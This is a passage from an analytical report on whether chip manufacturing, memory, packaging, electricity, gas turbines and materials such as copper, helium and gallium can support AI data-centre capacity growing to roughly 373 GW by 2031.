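TSMC discloses less about its expansion than ASML does, but its equipment orders give some indication. In ASML's July results interview, Fouquet said that customers were adding a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nm for AI and expanding 2 nm production as aggressively as possible. New buyers are also competing for machines, including Terafab, the factory Elon Musk is building in Texas to supply SpaceX and Tesla. ASML's plan includes deliveries to Terafab, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, but Patel doubts that a newcomer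 can quickly learn to make advanced wafers.

### How much each machine can produce

The 75 wafers an hour in Patel's calculation is far below ASML's specifications. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a discussion on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, user nl pointed out that recent ASML machines can expose 165 to 220 wafers an hour. At those speeds, the ceiling would be 400 to 500 GW a year instead of 200.

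ASML's speeds assume a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre. As a possible explanation, user nl suggests that chipmakers may use a higher dose to print finer patterns reliably, which slows the machine.

Wafer output also suggests that EUV machines run well below their specified speed. Even if every 3 and 5 nm wafer made in 2025 needed 20 EUV passes, the total would be only about 77 million passes. At 220 wafers an hour, 250 machines could complete more than 400 million passes a year, so these wafers would have used less than a fifth of the fleet's capacity. Memory, 2 nm chips and development work use some of the rest, but chipmakers with that much spare capacity would be unlikely to order every machine ASML can build. At Patel's rate, the same wafers would have used about half of the fleet's capacity.

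Even if 75 is right today, it probably won't be in 2031. ASML said in April that its current model can now expose 230 wafers an hour, that the next will reach 260, and that 330 is possible in 2031. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, told analysts in July that the machines it ships in 2027 will have about 45% more total wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026, though it will ship only 30% more machines. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in factories, many of which are software and need little downtime.

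Patel deliberately left these improvements out. If every machine delivered from 2026 exposes a third more wafers than older machines, AI's peak share on Europe 2031's path falls from 48% to about 41%.

Memory makers are using EUV for more layers of each wafer, as ASML reported in January, and this raises the number of EUV passes per gigawatt. But if power per unit of chip area rises by 7% a year, as Dean's trends imply, a gigawatt of chips in 2030 will need about a quarter less silicon than in 2026.

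ASML's newer "high-NA" EUV machines print finer details, which could further reduce the number of passes. Customers have described replacing three exposures with one. Intel already uses the machines for some products, but most chipmakers have not decided when to adopt them for mass production.

Chipmakers could also avoid EUV by making AI chips on older 7 nm lines, as Chinese companies do. Patel thinks this could happen if buyers become desperate enough, but not on a large scale, because the chips would be much slower and use more power for the same work. A gigawatt of these chips would do less computing but still count as a gigawatt in a forecast, so a severe EUV shortage could reduce the world's computing power by much more than it reduces the gigawatts of AI chips.

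### The memory shortage

Memory is the tightest limit at the end of 2026. The four American designers took about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% in 2024. Their share reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI has less confidence in its quarterly estimates than in its annual ones, but the share is clearly rising. Chips also need more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 in the H100.

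Nearly all HBM already goes to AI, so memory makers can produce more only by converting ordinary DRAM lines or building new ones. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so each gigabyte of HBM from a converted line means about three fewer gigabytes for phones and computers. The Decoder reports that this ratio could rise to nearly four.

The shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building factories. Patel says they started building again only after prices had risen sharply, and he expects no significant new factory space until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, some memory makers are increasing output at existing sites, and the American company Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan that made older chips. DRAM prices have roughly tripled, and memory accounts for about 30% of the big technology companies'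 investment in 2026.

AI chips could in principle use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, but their expensive processors would then spend most of their time waiting for data. A processor has limited space along its edges for memory connections, and over the same length of edge, HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second while ordinary DRAM moves at most about 0.13.

The IEA cites a memory limit of 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, which is equivalent to about 40 GW of facility power. That is just enough for the 38 GW that the logistic curve requires in 2027. But the requirement rises to 56 GW in 2028, when the first new memory factories will have only just opened. A delay of even six months in those factories could push growth below the curve.

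Supply should improve after that. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to grow by 75% in 2026, and its customers plan several very large factories. Still, the 80 GW needed in 2030 would take 13.6 million DRAM wafers, or more than 1.1 million a month. Patel says no chipmaker has yet reached a million a month on a single production process. Three companies make nearly all HBM, so each would need to devote roughly 380,000 wafers a month to AI on average.

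### Packaging

Packaging was the main bottleneck two years ago. Epoch AI estimates that AI designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. TSMC then expanded so quickly that their share fell to 84% by the end of 2025. Memory is now the more likely near-term bottleneck, because AI designers use 97% of HBM, though Haubert still considers packaging the main one.

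TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports, which put it at about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 38,000 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, with around 100,000 expected at the end of 2026. In 2025 AI designers used roughly 560,000 packaging wafers for chips that need 16 GW, or 35,000 wafers per gigawatt. At that ratio, TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 would be enough for about 34 GW of chips a year.

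TSMC would have to expand its packaging capacity by about 25% a year from the end of 2026 to package 80 GW of chips in 2030. Its capacity grew faster than that in each of the past three years, and packaging is much simpler than making the chips. Packaging could cause a shortage for a few quarters, especially when designs change, but it is unlikely to hold back growth for the rest of the decade.

### What would settle the dispute

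Machine deliveries are the easiest evidence to check, because ASML reports its sales every quarter. Deliveries of about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027 and at least 110 in 2028 would support the fleet assumed here. ASML will update its long-term plans for investors on 10 June 2027. It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The campus could allow more growth near the end of the decade.

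AI's share of EUV capacity matters more and is harder to measure. At Patel's rate, the fleet in the earlier table could make about 850 GW of AI chips from 2026 to 2031 if it made nothing else, so the total depends on AI's average share over those six years.

| AI's average share of EUV capacity, 2026–2031 | AI capacity added | Total at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 170 GW | 200 GW |
| 30% | 255 GW | 285 GW |
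| 40% | 340 GW | 370 GW |
| 50% | 425 GW | 455 GW |

These totals assume that no chips need replacing and that machines do not get faster. Enverus's 30% share for AI would lead to about 285 GW, while Europe 2031's path needs a 40% share. Europe 2031's calculation assumes that AI's share will be about twice its 2025 level, so the halving in it is less conservative than it looks.

AI's share of processor wafers will give an early indication of whether the path is holding. Epoch AI put that share at 10% of 3 and 5 nm wafers in 2025, and it would have to rise several-fold by 2028. Output in 2026 will also test Patel's rate of 3.5 lithography machines per gigawatt. At that rate, the 36 GW that Europe 2031's current growth rate implies for this year would occupy 46% of the fleet, about double AI's share in 2025. If the 36 GW arrives without such a large shift away from other products, each machine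 must be producing more than Patel assumed, and the lithography ceiling is higher than 200 GW.

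## Whether enough electricity can be generated and connected

The path in Europe 2031 adds about 343 GW of AI capacity, an average of 57 GW a year if spread over six years or 69 GW a year over five. Even if factories make enough chips, each gigawatt also needs power plants, power lines, a grid connection, transformers and some form of backup.

The world can probably generate enough electricity. Getting it to particular sites by the time the chips arrive is harder, especially in the United States, where Dean expected most of the world's AI capacity to be.

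### How much generation the path requires

A power plant's average output can be far below its maximum. A gas or nuclear plant can run most of the time, while a solar farm in a good location averages about 20% of its maximum. New AI capacity of 57 GW would also draw less than its maximum, averaging 29 to 40 GW at a load factor of 50% to 70%.

In the IEA's forecast, Spencer and Singh expect data centres to use about 535 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, which is slightly less than 10% of the growth in the world's electricity demand. This implies that total demand will grow by about 5,500 TWh in six years, so the average output of the world's power plants would have to rise by about 105 GW each year.

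*China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage. The average output figures in the table assume that the Chinese plants produce 15% to 20% of their maximum. They also assume that a quarter of the US total is storage, which generates no electricity, and that the rest averages 30% of its maximum.

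| | Maximum output or draw | Average output or draw |
|---|---|---|
| World, yearly growth in supply to 2030 | – | about 105 GW |
| China, wind and solar added in 2025 | 434 GW | 65–87 GW |
| United States, generation and storage added in 2025 | 53 GW | about 12 GW |
| New AI capacity per year on the path to 373 GW | 57 GW | 29–40 GW |

The 343 GW of new AI capacity would use 1,500 to 2,100 TWh a year. The IEA's forecast already includes a little over 300 TWh of growth from AI, so the world's electricity supply would have to grow about a fifth to a third faster than the IEA expects. That is a large increase, but the wind and solar plants China built in 2025 will produce about twice as much electricity a year as the AI capacity added in one year would use.

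The United States is in a weaker position. If it hosts half of the new AI capacity, as Bain expects for computing demand generally, AI alone will need an extra 14 to 20 GW of average output there every year. The plants the country added in 2025 provide about 12 GW, and they also have to serve other new customers and replace plants that close.

Annual averages also leave out timing. A grid has to meet demand in its worst hour, perhaps on a hot evening after sunset. It can have plenty of electricity over the year and still have none to spare for a new data centre in that hour.

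### From the power plant to the data centre

A typical American data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). Most of the equipment and approvals needed to power it take longer to obtain. The other lead times below are from Spencer and Singh, except the one for transmission lines, which is from IFP, an American think tank.

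| Step | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 18–24 months after permits |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |
| New transmission lines | up to 10 years in the United States |

Gas turbines are in high demand because they can run day and night. Javier Cavada of the manufacturer Mitsubishi Power says in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that global demand for gas-fired capacity now exceeds 100 GW a year, up from an average of 30 GW in the decade before Covid-19. Factories can make only 60 to 70 GW of turbines a year, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*.

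Three manufacturers have about 66% of the world's gas turbine manufacturing capacity, according to BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*. That share would be 40 to 46 GW a year. Jaffe (2026) puts their backlogs at 116 GW for GE Vernova, 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines, a total of 220 GW. At full capacity, they would need about five years to clear these backlogs, which matches the lead time in the table.

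BloombergNEF expects turbine makers' production capacity to rise by more than half, to 102 GW a year by 2030. But Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* points out that few foundries can make the heat-resistant blades inside a turbine, so adding assembly halls is not enough. GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the quarter that Jaffe describes. At that rate, 12 GW a year, its backlog would last almost ten years. AlgeriaTech puts the company's current output higher, at about 20 GW a year, and reports targets of 24 GW by 2028 and about 30 GW by 2030. GE Vernova can deliver its backlog by 2031 only if it comes close to those targets.

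Some turbines in the backlog may never be built, because GE Vernova's 116 GW includes reservations for production slots as well as firm orders. In the second quarter of 2026, customers turned 10 GW of reservations into orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). If customers with remaining reservations drop out, buyers further back in the queue will get their turbines sooner. BloombergNEF warns that manufacturers could have too much capacity if demand for power weakens.

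Nuclear power will contribute little by 2031. Data-centre companies had agreements covering 45 GW of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, but the IEA does not expect the first of these projects until around 2030.

**Transmission and grid connection.** Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. When transmission lines are full, grid operators have to run expensive plants near their customers instead of cheaper ones further away. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost the country $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before, according to the article.

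The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are stalled in connection queues. This figure combines power plants, storage and large consumers such as data centres, so it does not measure unmet demand. But a new solar farm that cannot connect cannot supply a data centre elsewhere on the same grid.

**Substations and transformers.** Transformers lower the voltage of power from transmission lines, usually in several stages, before it reaches the servers. Transformer makers can expand faster than turbine makers. Industrial Info describes a $150 million project to double a North Carolina factory's capacity to 420 medium-sized power transformers a year, with production possible from 2028. If each transformer carried 50 MW, the extra 210 a year could handle about 10 GW. A few dozen such expansions would make a large difference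 by 2031, but they would come too late for data centres that open in 2027.

When a power plant breaks down, other plants on the grid normally make up the shortfall. A data centre that runs entirely on its own turbines has to provide its own spares, and the IEA finds that it needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand. Unlike in ordinary data centres, the power use of AI servers can also repeatedly jump or fall by more than half of the rated maximum within a second. Batteries smooth out these swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

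### The case that electricity will hold AI back

The IEA's November outlook emphasises the grid. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where plans far exceed what the grid can now support. It also lists connection delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging among the limits on growth.

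These comparisons show that many of the plans will fail, but they are less useful for estimating how much developers will build. Developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site, as Goldman Sachs notes, so the same data centre can appear in the plans for both Texas and Virginia.

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. This is the paper's starting premise, so it is not separate evidence that power is scarcer than chips.

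Goldman Sachs has better evidence, because its forecast uses data on individual sites, including permits and satellite images. In the past, about 72% of data centres due to open within a year did so on time. The bank expects this to fall to about 60% for capacity due within the next year and 50% for capacity due within two. Shortages of equipment and labour are the most common causes of delay, so these figures do not measure the effect of electricity alone.

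Goldman Sachs's forecast probably already accounts for the 50% to 60% figure, so halving it would count the discount twice. The bank describes American additions of 13.6 GW in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027, up from 8.5 GW in 2025, as "scheduled". For 2026, it also gives 2.2 GW completed in the first quarter and 11.5 GW expected in the other three after allowing for delays. These add up to 13.7 GW, almost exactly the "scheduled" figure.

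Goldman Sachs appears to expect American data centres to grow more than four times as fast in 2027 as in 2025, despite delays. The logistic curve to 373 GW requires 38 GW of new AI capacity worldwide in 2027. The United States could host more than half of that even if a quarter of its new data centres were not for AI.

Goldman Sachs does expect trouble in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, where grids are adding too little generation for the data centres planned there and may have to turn some away. It expects only slightly tighter supply in Texas, which is building many power plants. The Texas grid operator, however, forecasts a power shortage in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress. The two forecasts cover different years, and the operator may be counting projects that Goldman Sachs expects to fail.

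Local opposition is a separate obstacle. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects. At $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, that comes to 2 to 2.5 GW, or more if the $98 billion does not cover the chips. The United States added 8.5 GW in all of 2025.

On 3 November 2026, American voters also sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. Many state governments are still trying to attract data centres, and at least 37 states had tax incentives for them in late 2025. A developer that loses a local vote can therefore often move, but it may have to give up a site with a good grid connection and start again.

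### The case that buyers can pay for a way around the shortage

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. An important reason is that companies spending heavily on chips will also pay extra for reliable electricity, as the newsletter *The real bottleneck* notes, citing Epoch AI among its sources.

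At a load factor of 70%, a one-gigawatt AI data centre uses about 6.1 TWh a year. At $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, that electricity costs about $0.5 billion. Long-term contracts for the computing bring in $10 to $20 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore cost the owner about as much as opening one to three weeks late.

Power equipment is also cheap compared with chips. Wood Mackenzie expects gas turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt in 2027, almost three times the 2019 price. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, and turbines would add only 2% to 3% to that, even if the site had 70% more turbine capacity than it needed. The rest of the power plant costs more than the turbines, but AI companies can still outbid almost any other customer.

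Developers are already trying to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating power on site. They have proposed about 70 GW, nearly all of it in the United States, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter about the IEA's April report. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. It doubts that this is faster for most developers, because they have to wait for turbines instead.

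Solar power with batteries avoids the wait for turbines. To supply one gigawatt around the clock in a sunny place, a developer needs about 5 GW of panels and perhaps 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. At round prices of $1 per watt for installed panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, this costs about $9 billion, roughly a fifth as much as the data centre. It also requires on the order of 100 square kilometres of land and another source of power for long cloudy periods. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without a turbine, are another option.

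The cheapest way for a data centre to get power sooner may be to agree to draw less from the grid when demand is highest, either by cutting its use or by switching to batteries or generators. Utilities build grids for those few hours, so there is spare capacity for most of the year, and they may be able to connect a flexible site before building new plants or lines. A one-gigawatt site would lose $100 to $200 million in revenue if it shut down completely for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, compared with $10 to $20 billion if it waited a year for a normal connection.

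The IEA estimates that flexible connections, together with equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, could allow up to 1,600 GW of the projects waiting in grid queues worldwide to connect in the near term. That total is far more than the 343 GW of growth on Europe 2031's path, though only part of it is data centres. The estimate depends on regulators changing their rules, which takes time.

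Companies can also put data centres where power is available. Users rarely notice whether a model runs in Texas or Norway, and an Epoch AI study by Sevilla and Troynikov describes how a developer could spread a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. After touring China's AI hubs, the technology analyst Rui Ma wrote that hosts "treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). But American export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, so Chinese power cannot easily make up for a shortage in the United States.

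### Whether this still works in 2031

Buyers can pay to be supplied ahead of others, but increasing the total supply takes time. This matters little while AI needs only a small part of what suppliers make. But by the end of the decade, reaching 373 GW requires about twice as much new capacity each year as in 2027, and AI companies would increasingly be bidding against each other.

Gas turbine manufacturers would make about 520 GW of turbines from 2026 through 2031 if their annual output rose steadily from 65 GW in 2026 to 102 GW in 2030 and then levelled off. Running all 343 GW of new AI capacity on its own turbines, with the spares the IEA considers necessary, would take 446 to 583 GW, or roughly the industry's entire output over those six years. If AI companies bought a quarter of that output, they could power 76 to 100 GW of AI capacity. Turbines take about five years to arrive, so many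 of those that will be running in 2031 already have buyers, though an AI company could pay a buyer to give up its place in the queue.

The IEA's estimate for on-site gas is lower still, at 15 to 27 GW. That would cover only 6% to 10% of the 270 GW that the path adds by the end of 2030. The grid would have to supply most of the rest, unless developers use solar power and batteries on a scale the IEA does not expect.

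Solar panels would not run short. At a load factor of 70%, the 343 GW would draw 240 GW on average. Supplying that would take about 1,200 GW of panels, or 200 GW a year, which is less than half of the wind and solar capacity China installed in 2025. Land, permits and batteries would be harder to obtain, especially near cities.

Flexible use also becomes less effective as AI grows. The first data centres on a grid may need to cut back for only a few dozen hours a year. As more arrive, they use up the spare capacity in quieter hours, and each has to cut back for longer. If the United States hosted half of 373 GW, these data centres would draw about 130 GW at a load factor of 70%, or 18% of the country's peak demand in 2024. Goldman Sachs expects data centres of all kinds to reach 8.5% of the summer peak in 2027. At 18%, flexibility could still save time, but the country would also need many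 new power plants.

Goldman Sachs expects the United States to add 13.6 GW of data centres in 2026 and 36.3 GW in 2027. If the country kept adding 36.3 GW a year through 2031, it would add 195 GW in total. If 70% to 85% of that were for AI, AI capacity would grow by 137 to 166 GW. By this rough estimate, the United States would come close to adding the 172 GW that makes up half of the growth on Europe 2031's path.

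If power and other delays hold American additions to half that rate from 2027, the United States would add about 73 to 89 GW of AI capacity. The world would then reach about 280 GW in 2031 instead of 373, unless other countries took the remaining chips. Even at 280 GW, the world's AI capacity would have grown more than ninefold in six years.

Electricity therefore seems more likely to slow and relocate the build-out than to stop it. The greatest risk is in 2028 to 2030, when the path requires 56 to 80 GW of new AI capacity a year but many new turbine factories, power lines and grid connections will not be ready. By 2031 suppliers will have had five years to respond to the boom, if they invest now rather than wait to see whether it lasts.

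### Signs that power has become the tightest limit

The clearest evidence that power is scarcer than chips would be finished chips piling up in warehouses until sites have electricity. If chips were scarcer, buildings with a working power supply would stand partly empty. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips were sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 cannot show which is scarcer, because it assumes a delay of one or two quarters between sale and operation and does not measure what companies are waiting for. If that delay grew to a year while sites waited for electricity, power would have become the limit.

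Some prices can also help show whether chips or electricity are in short supply. The rising rental price of AI chips is consistent with either shortage, because customers are renting chips that already have power. If electricity became the limit, rents would stay high while Nvidia and its competitors found it harder to sell new chips. Buildings with a grid connection would become more valuable, and developers would resell their places in the queue for turbines at a large premium.

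American completions will provide an early test of the projections based on chip supply. To meet Goldman Sachs's forecast, developers had to finish an average of 3.8 GW in each of the last three quarters of 2026, up from 2.2 GW in the first, and must then average about 9 GW a quarter in 2027. If completions fall far short while chip deliveries keep growing, those projections will need a separate limit for power. On-site power projects are also worth watching. Renewable Energy Industry counts more than 29 GW of gas-fired plants of all kinds under construction in the United States at the start of 2026 and another 159 GW in development. The share that gets turbines will show how much developers can speed up new power supply by spending more.

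## Whether metals, gases, fuel and water could run short

The highest projections of AI capacity leave out most of the metals, gases, fuel and water that turbines, power lines and chips depend on. A material could limit AI capacity in three ways: there could be too little of it in the ground, mines and wells could produce too little each year even with plenty left, or a government or a war could cut off part of an otherwise sufficient supply.

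Geological surveys show whether the ground holds enough of a material. Whether yearly output is enough depends on how fast producers can expand and how much less other buyers would use if the price rose. The risk of an interruption depends on how much of the supply comes from one place, how much buyers have in storage and how soon they could buy elsewhere. For example, China produces up to 98% of the world's gallium, but its share of mineral reserves is much smaller, according to the US Geological Survey's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). This concentration of production is a reason to worry about export bans, but it doesn't suggest that the world will run out of gallium.

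### How much copper the path would take

Copper needs the most thorough check because servers, cooling systems, power lines and power plants all contain a lot of it. The total copper required is the amount per megawatt times the roughly 340,000 MW that would be added to reach 373 GW. However, published estimates of copper per megawatt differ by a factor of more than ten.

The most widely quoted figure for copper use per megawatt comes from a single data centre, Microsoft's in Chicago. It contains 2,177 tonnes of copper, according to the mining company BHP's *Why AI tools and data centres are driving copper demand* (2025), and has a capacity of 80 MW, according to *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026). That makes 27 tonnes per megawatt. But Microsoft built it in 2009, long before today's AI servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch*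 points out.

Analysts at the bank Macquarie expected a modern data centre to need 4.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt, partly because operators are replacing copper data cables with optical fibre. J.P. Morgan and Bloomberg Intelligence estimated between 20 and 40 tonnes, calculated from S&P Global's (2024) report that Macquarie's figure was 10.5% to 21% of theirs. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) uses 39 tonnes for AI training centres, or 47 in China, where operators often install two of every piece of power equipment. Mining companies including BHP and Rio Tinto, which benefit when investors expect high demand, supported that study. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, has suggested 66 tonnes, but its figure includes refits over the building's life.

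These estimates exclude the power plants and lines that supply the building. S&P Global expects that infrastructure to use 1 million tonnes of copper in 2040, when the world adds 36 GW of data centres. That is another 28 tonnes per megawatt, which brings the total to 67 tonnes.

*Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040* (Jardim, 2026), from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, gives a higher multiple. It puts metal use, including on-site power and the grid, at three to four times the amount inside the data centre. Applying this to S&P Global's 39 tonnes gives 117 to 156 tonnes, which is too high for copper alone because the multiple also covers aluminium, which makes up most of the metal in the grid.

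The world's mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's annual summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). At that rate, they would produce about 138 million tonnes from 2026 through 2031.

| Estimate | Copper per MW | Copper for 340,000 MW | Share of six years' mine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie, data centre only | 4.2 t | 1.4 million t | 1% |
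| Microsoft's Chicago data centre | 27 t | 9 million t | 7% |
| S&P Global, AI training centre | 39 t | 13 million t | 10% |
| Schneider Electric, with refits | 66 t | 22 million t | 16% |
| S&P Global, with grid and generation | 67 t | 23 million t | 17% |
| S&P Global's 39 t with Wood Mackenzie's multiple | 117–156 t | 40–53 million t | 29–38% |

If the estimates refer to IT power rather than facility power, these totals would fall by up to 29%. The 67-tonne estimate seems the most useful because it covers the power supply without counting aluminium as copper, but it is still rough, since estimates of data centres' copper use differ widely. S&P Global estimates that data centres used 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, while Ansar and colleagues estimate that data-centre construction from 2023 to 2025 used only 100,000 to 150,000 tonnes.

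### Whether mines can supply it

There is enough copper in the ground. Flanagan puts world reserves, the copper that companies could mine profitably today, at 980 million tonnes. Even the highest total in the table is about 5% of that, and geologists have identified another half a billion tonnes beyond the reserves.

Yearly copper output is a harder problem. The path adds about 80 GW in 2030, its peak year. At 67 tonnes of copper per megawatt, that would take 5.4 million tonnes, almost a quarter of what the world mined in 2025. S&P Global already expects total copper demand to grow from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, or about 0.8 million tonnes a year at first. The path would add roughly another 0.7 million a year until 2030, nearly doubling the growth suppliers must meet.

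Nearly all the copper available by 2031 will come from scrap and from mines that are already operating or under construction, because years or even decades can pass between the first investment in a mine and its first copper, as Ansar and colleagues note. World mine output was about 23 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025, even though prices rose 40% in 2025, according to *The world's top 10 biggest copper mines* (2026). The IEA expects existing and announced mines to fall about 25% short of what the world will need in 2035.

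If copper supply did not grow at all, AI data centre builders could still get what they need by outbidding other buyers. At the record price of January 2026, $14,500 a tonne, 67,000 tonnes would cost just under $1 billion. That is about 2% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so even a doubling of the price would hardly affect the decision to build one. In this extreme case, everyone else would have about 15% less copper than they use now.

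S&P Global names air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and construction as the areas where buyers are most likely to switch from copper to aluminium or other materials. Aluminium has about 60% of copper's conductivity, so the wires have to be thicker, which is acceptable in an overhead power line but a problem in a crowded server hall. Within data centres, S&P Global sees a shift away from copper only in the cables between racks, where fibre could save 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt.

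Many utilities need a regulator's approval before they can pass higher copper costs on to customers, so a copper shortage is more likely to delay the power lines that serve a data centre than the data centre itself.

Copper supply also holds up fairly well when mine output is disrupted. Indonesia's mine output fell by about 30% in 2025, from 1,010,000 to 710,000 tonnes, but the rounded world total did not change. Refining is more concentrated than mining, and China produces almost half of the world's refined copper.

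Grain-oriented electrical steel could cause more trouble than copper ore. Transformer cores need it, few companies make it, and Ansar and colleagues describe the shortage as extreme. Iron is abundant, so the limit is the number of mills equipped to make this steel. Mills can expand faster than mines, but until they do, the shortage adds to the wait for transformers.

### Helium and the war in Iran

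Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers and lithography machines. The world produced about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, including 81 million from the United States and 63 million from Qatar, according to *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026). Known resources would last about two centuries at that rate.

AI uses a small share of the world's helium. In the United States, semiconductors, optical fibre and controlled atmospheres together account for 17% of helium use. If that share held worldwide and AI chips made up a tenth of it, AI would use just under 2% of the world's supply. The path requires producing five times as many gigawatts of chips in 2030 as in 2025, which would raise AI's use to 8% or 9% of 2025 helium output. The worldwide 17% and the tenth for AI chips are both guesses, and the chip industry's share is probably higher in Asia.

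The war that began on 28 February 2026 disrupted the world's helium supply. Early in the conflict, an Iranian drone struck Ras Laffan, which produces all of Qatar's helium, according to Voronoi, a data visualisation site. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's route to the sea. Russia then imposed controls on its own helium exports in April, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026), and China restricted its exports on 10 July, according to *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026). In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) put the lost supply at about 30% of the world total.

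Taiwan was especially exposed. Hsiao (2026) calculated in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Qatar supplied nearly 88% of Taiwan's imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. In June, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named helium as an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*).

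Yet there is no sign that AI chip output fell. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Early in the war, the memory maker SK Hynix said it had diverse suppliers and enough helium in stock. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American manufacturer, reported that one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. But Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Chips take several months to make, so most of those shipped in the third quarter were in production during the shortage.

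Buyers found other suppliers, and by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Less essential users could also cut back. Lifting gas, welding, diving and leak detection together take 35% of American helium, and Goodin lists substitutes for the first three. Helium cost only about $12 per cubic metre before the war, so chipmakers can pay many times that.

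This experience is reassuring about the loss of one large producer, but Asian chipmakers now depend on another, the United States. *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) describes this change as a realignment of supply. The US government sold its helium reserve in 2024, so there would be less helium to draw on if American production failed while Qatar's was still offline.

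### Minor metals and quartz

China dominates the supply of several metals that the electronics industry uses in small amounts. It makes about 99% of the world's newly refined gallium and about 60% of its germanium, according to Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*. The IEA estimates that China also refines more than 90% of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Chinese officials have already used this position by requiring export licences for gallium from 2023 and banning sales to the United States in December 2024, according to Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*.

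AI processors are mainly silicon, but some of the power electronics and lasers around them use gallium, usually in very thin layers. A 200-millimetre wafer with a gallium nitride layer a few thousandths of a millimetre thick contains about a gram of gallium. Even if every gigawatt needed as many of these wafers as processor wafers, about 61,000, the 80 GW added in 2030 would use around 5 tonnes. Manufacturing losses could multiply that several times, but Chinese producers alone held about 110 tonnes in stock at the end of 2025, according to Asian Metal's *Gallium Industry Annual Report 2025*.

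American companies imported only $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*. AI companies could easily pay a hundred times as much. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium and zinc production, so refineries could also recover more of it, and USGS names Germany, Kazakhstan and South Korea as possible producers. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* argues that the G7 countries could recover significant amounts of gallium and germanium compared with demand, but that companies will need government support to try because the markets are so small.

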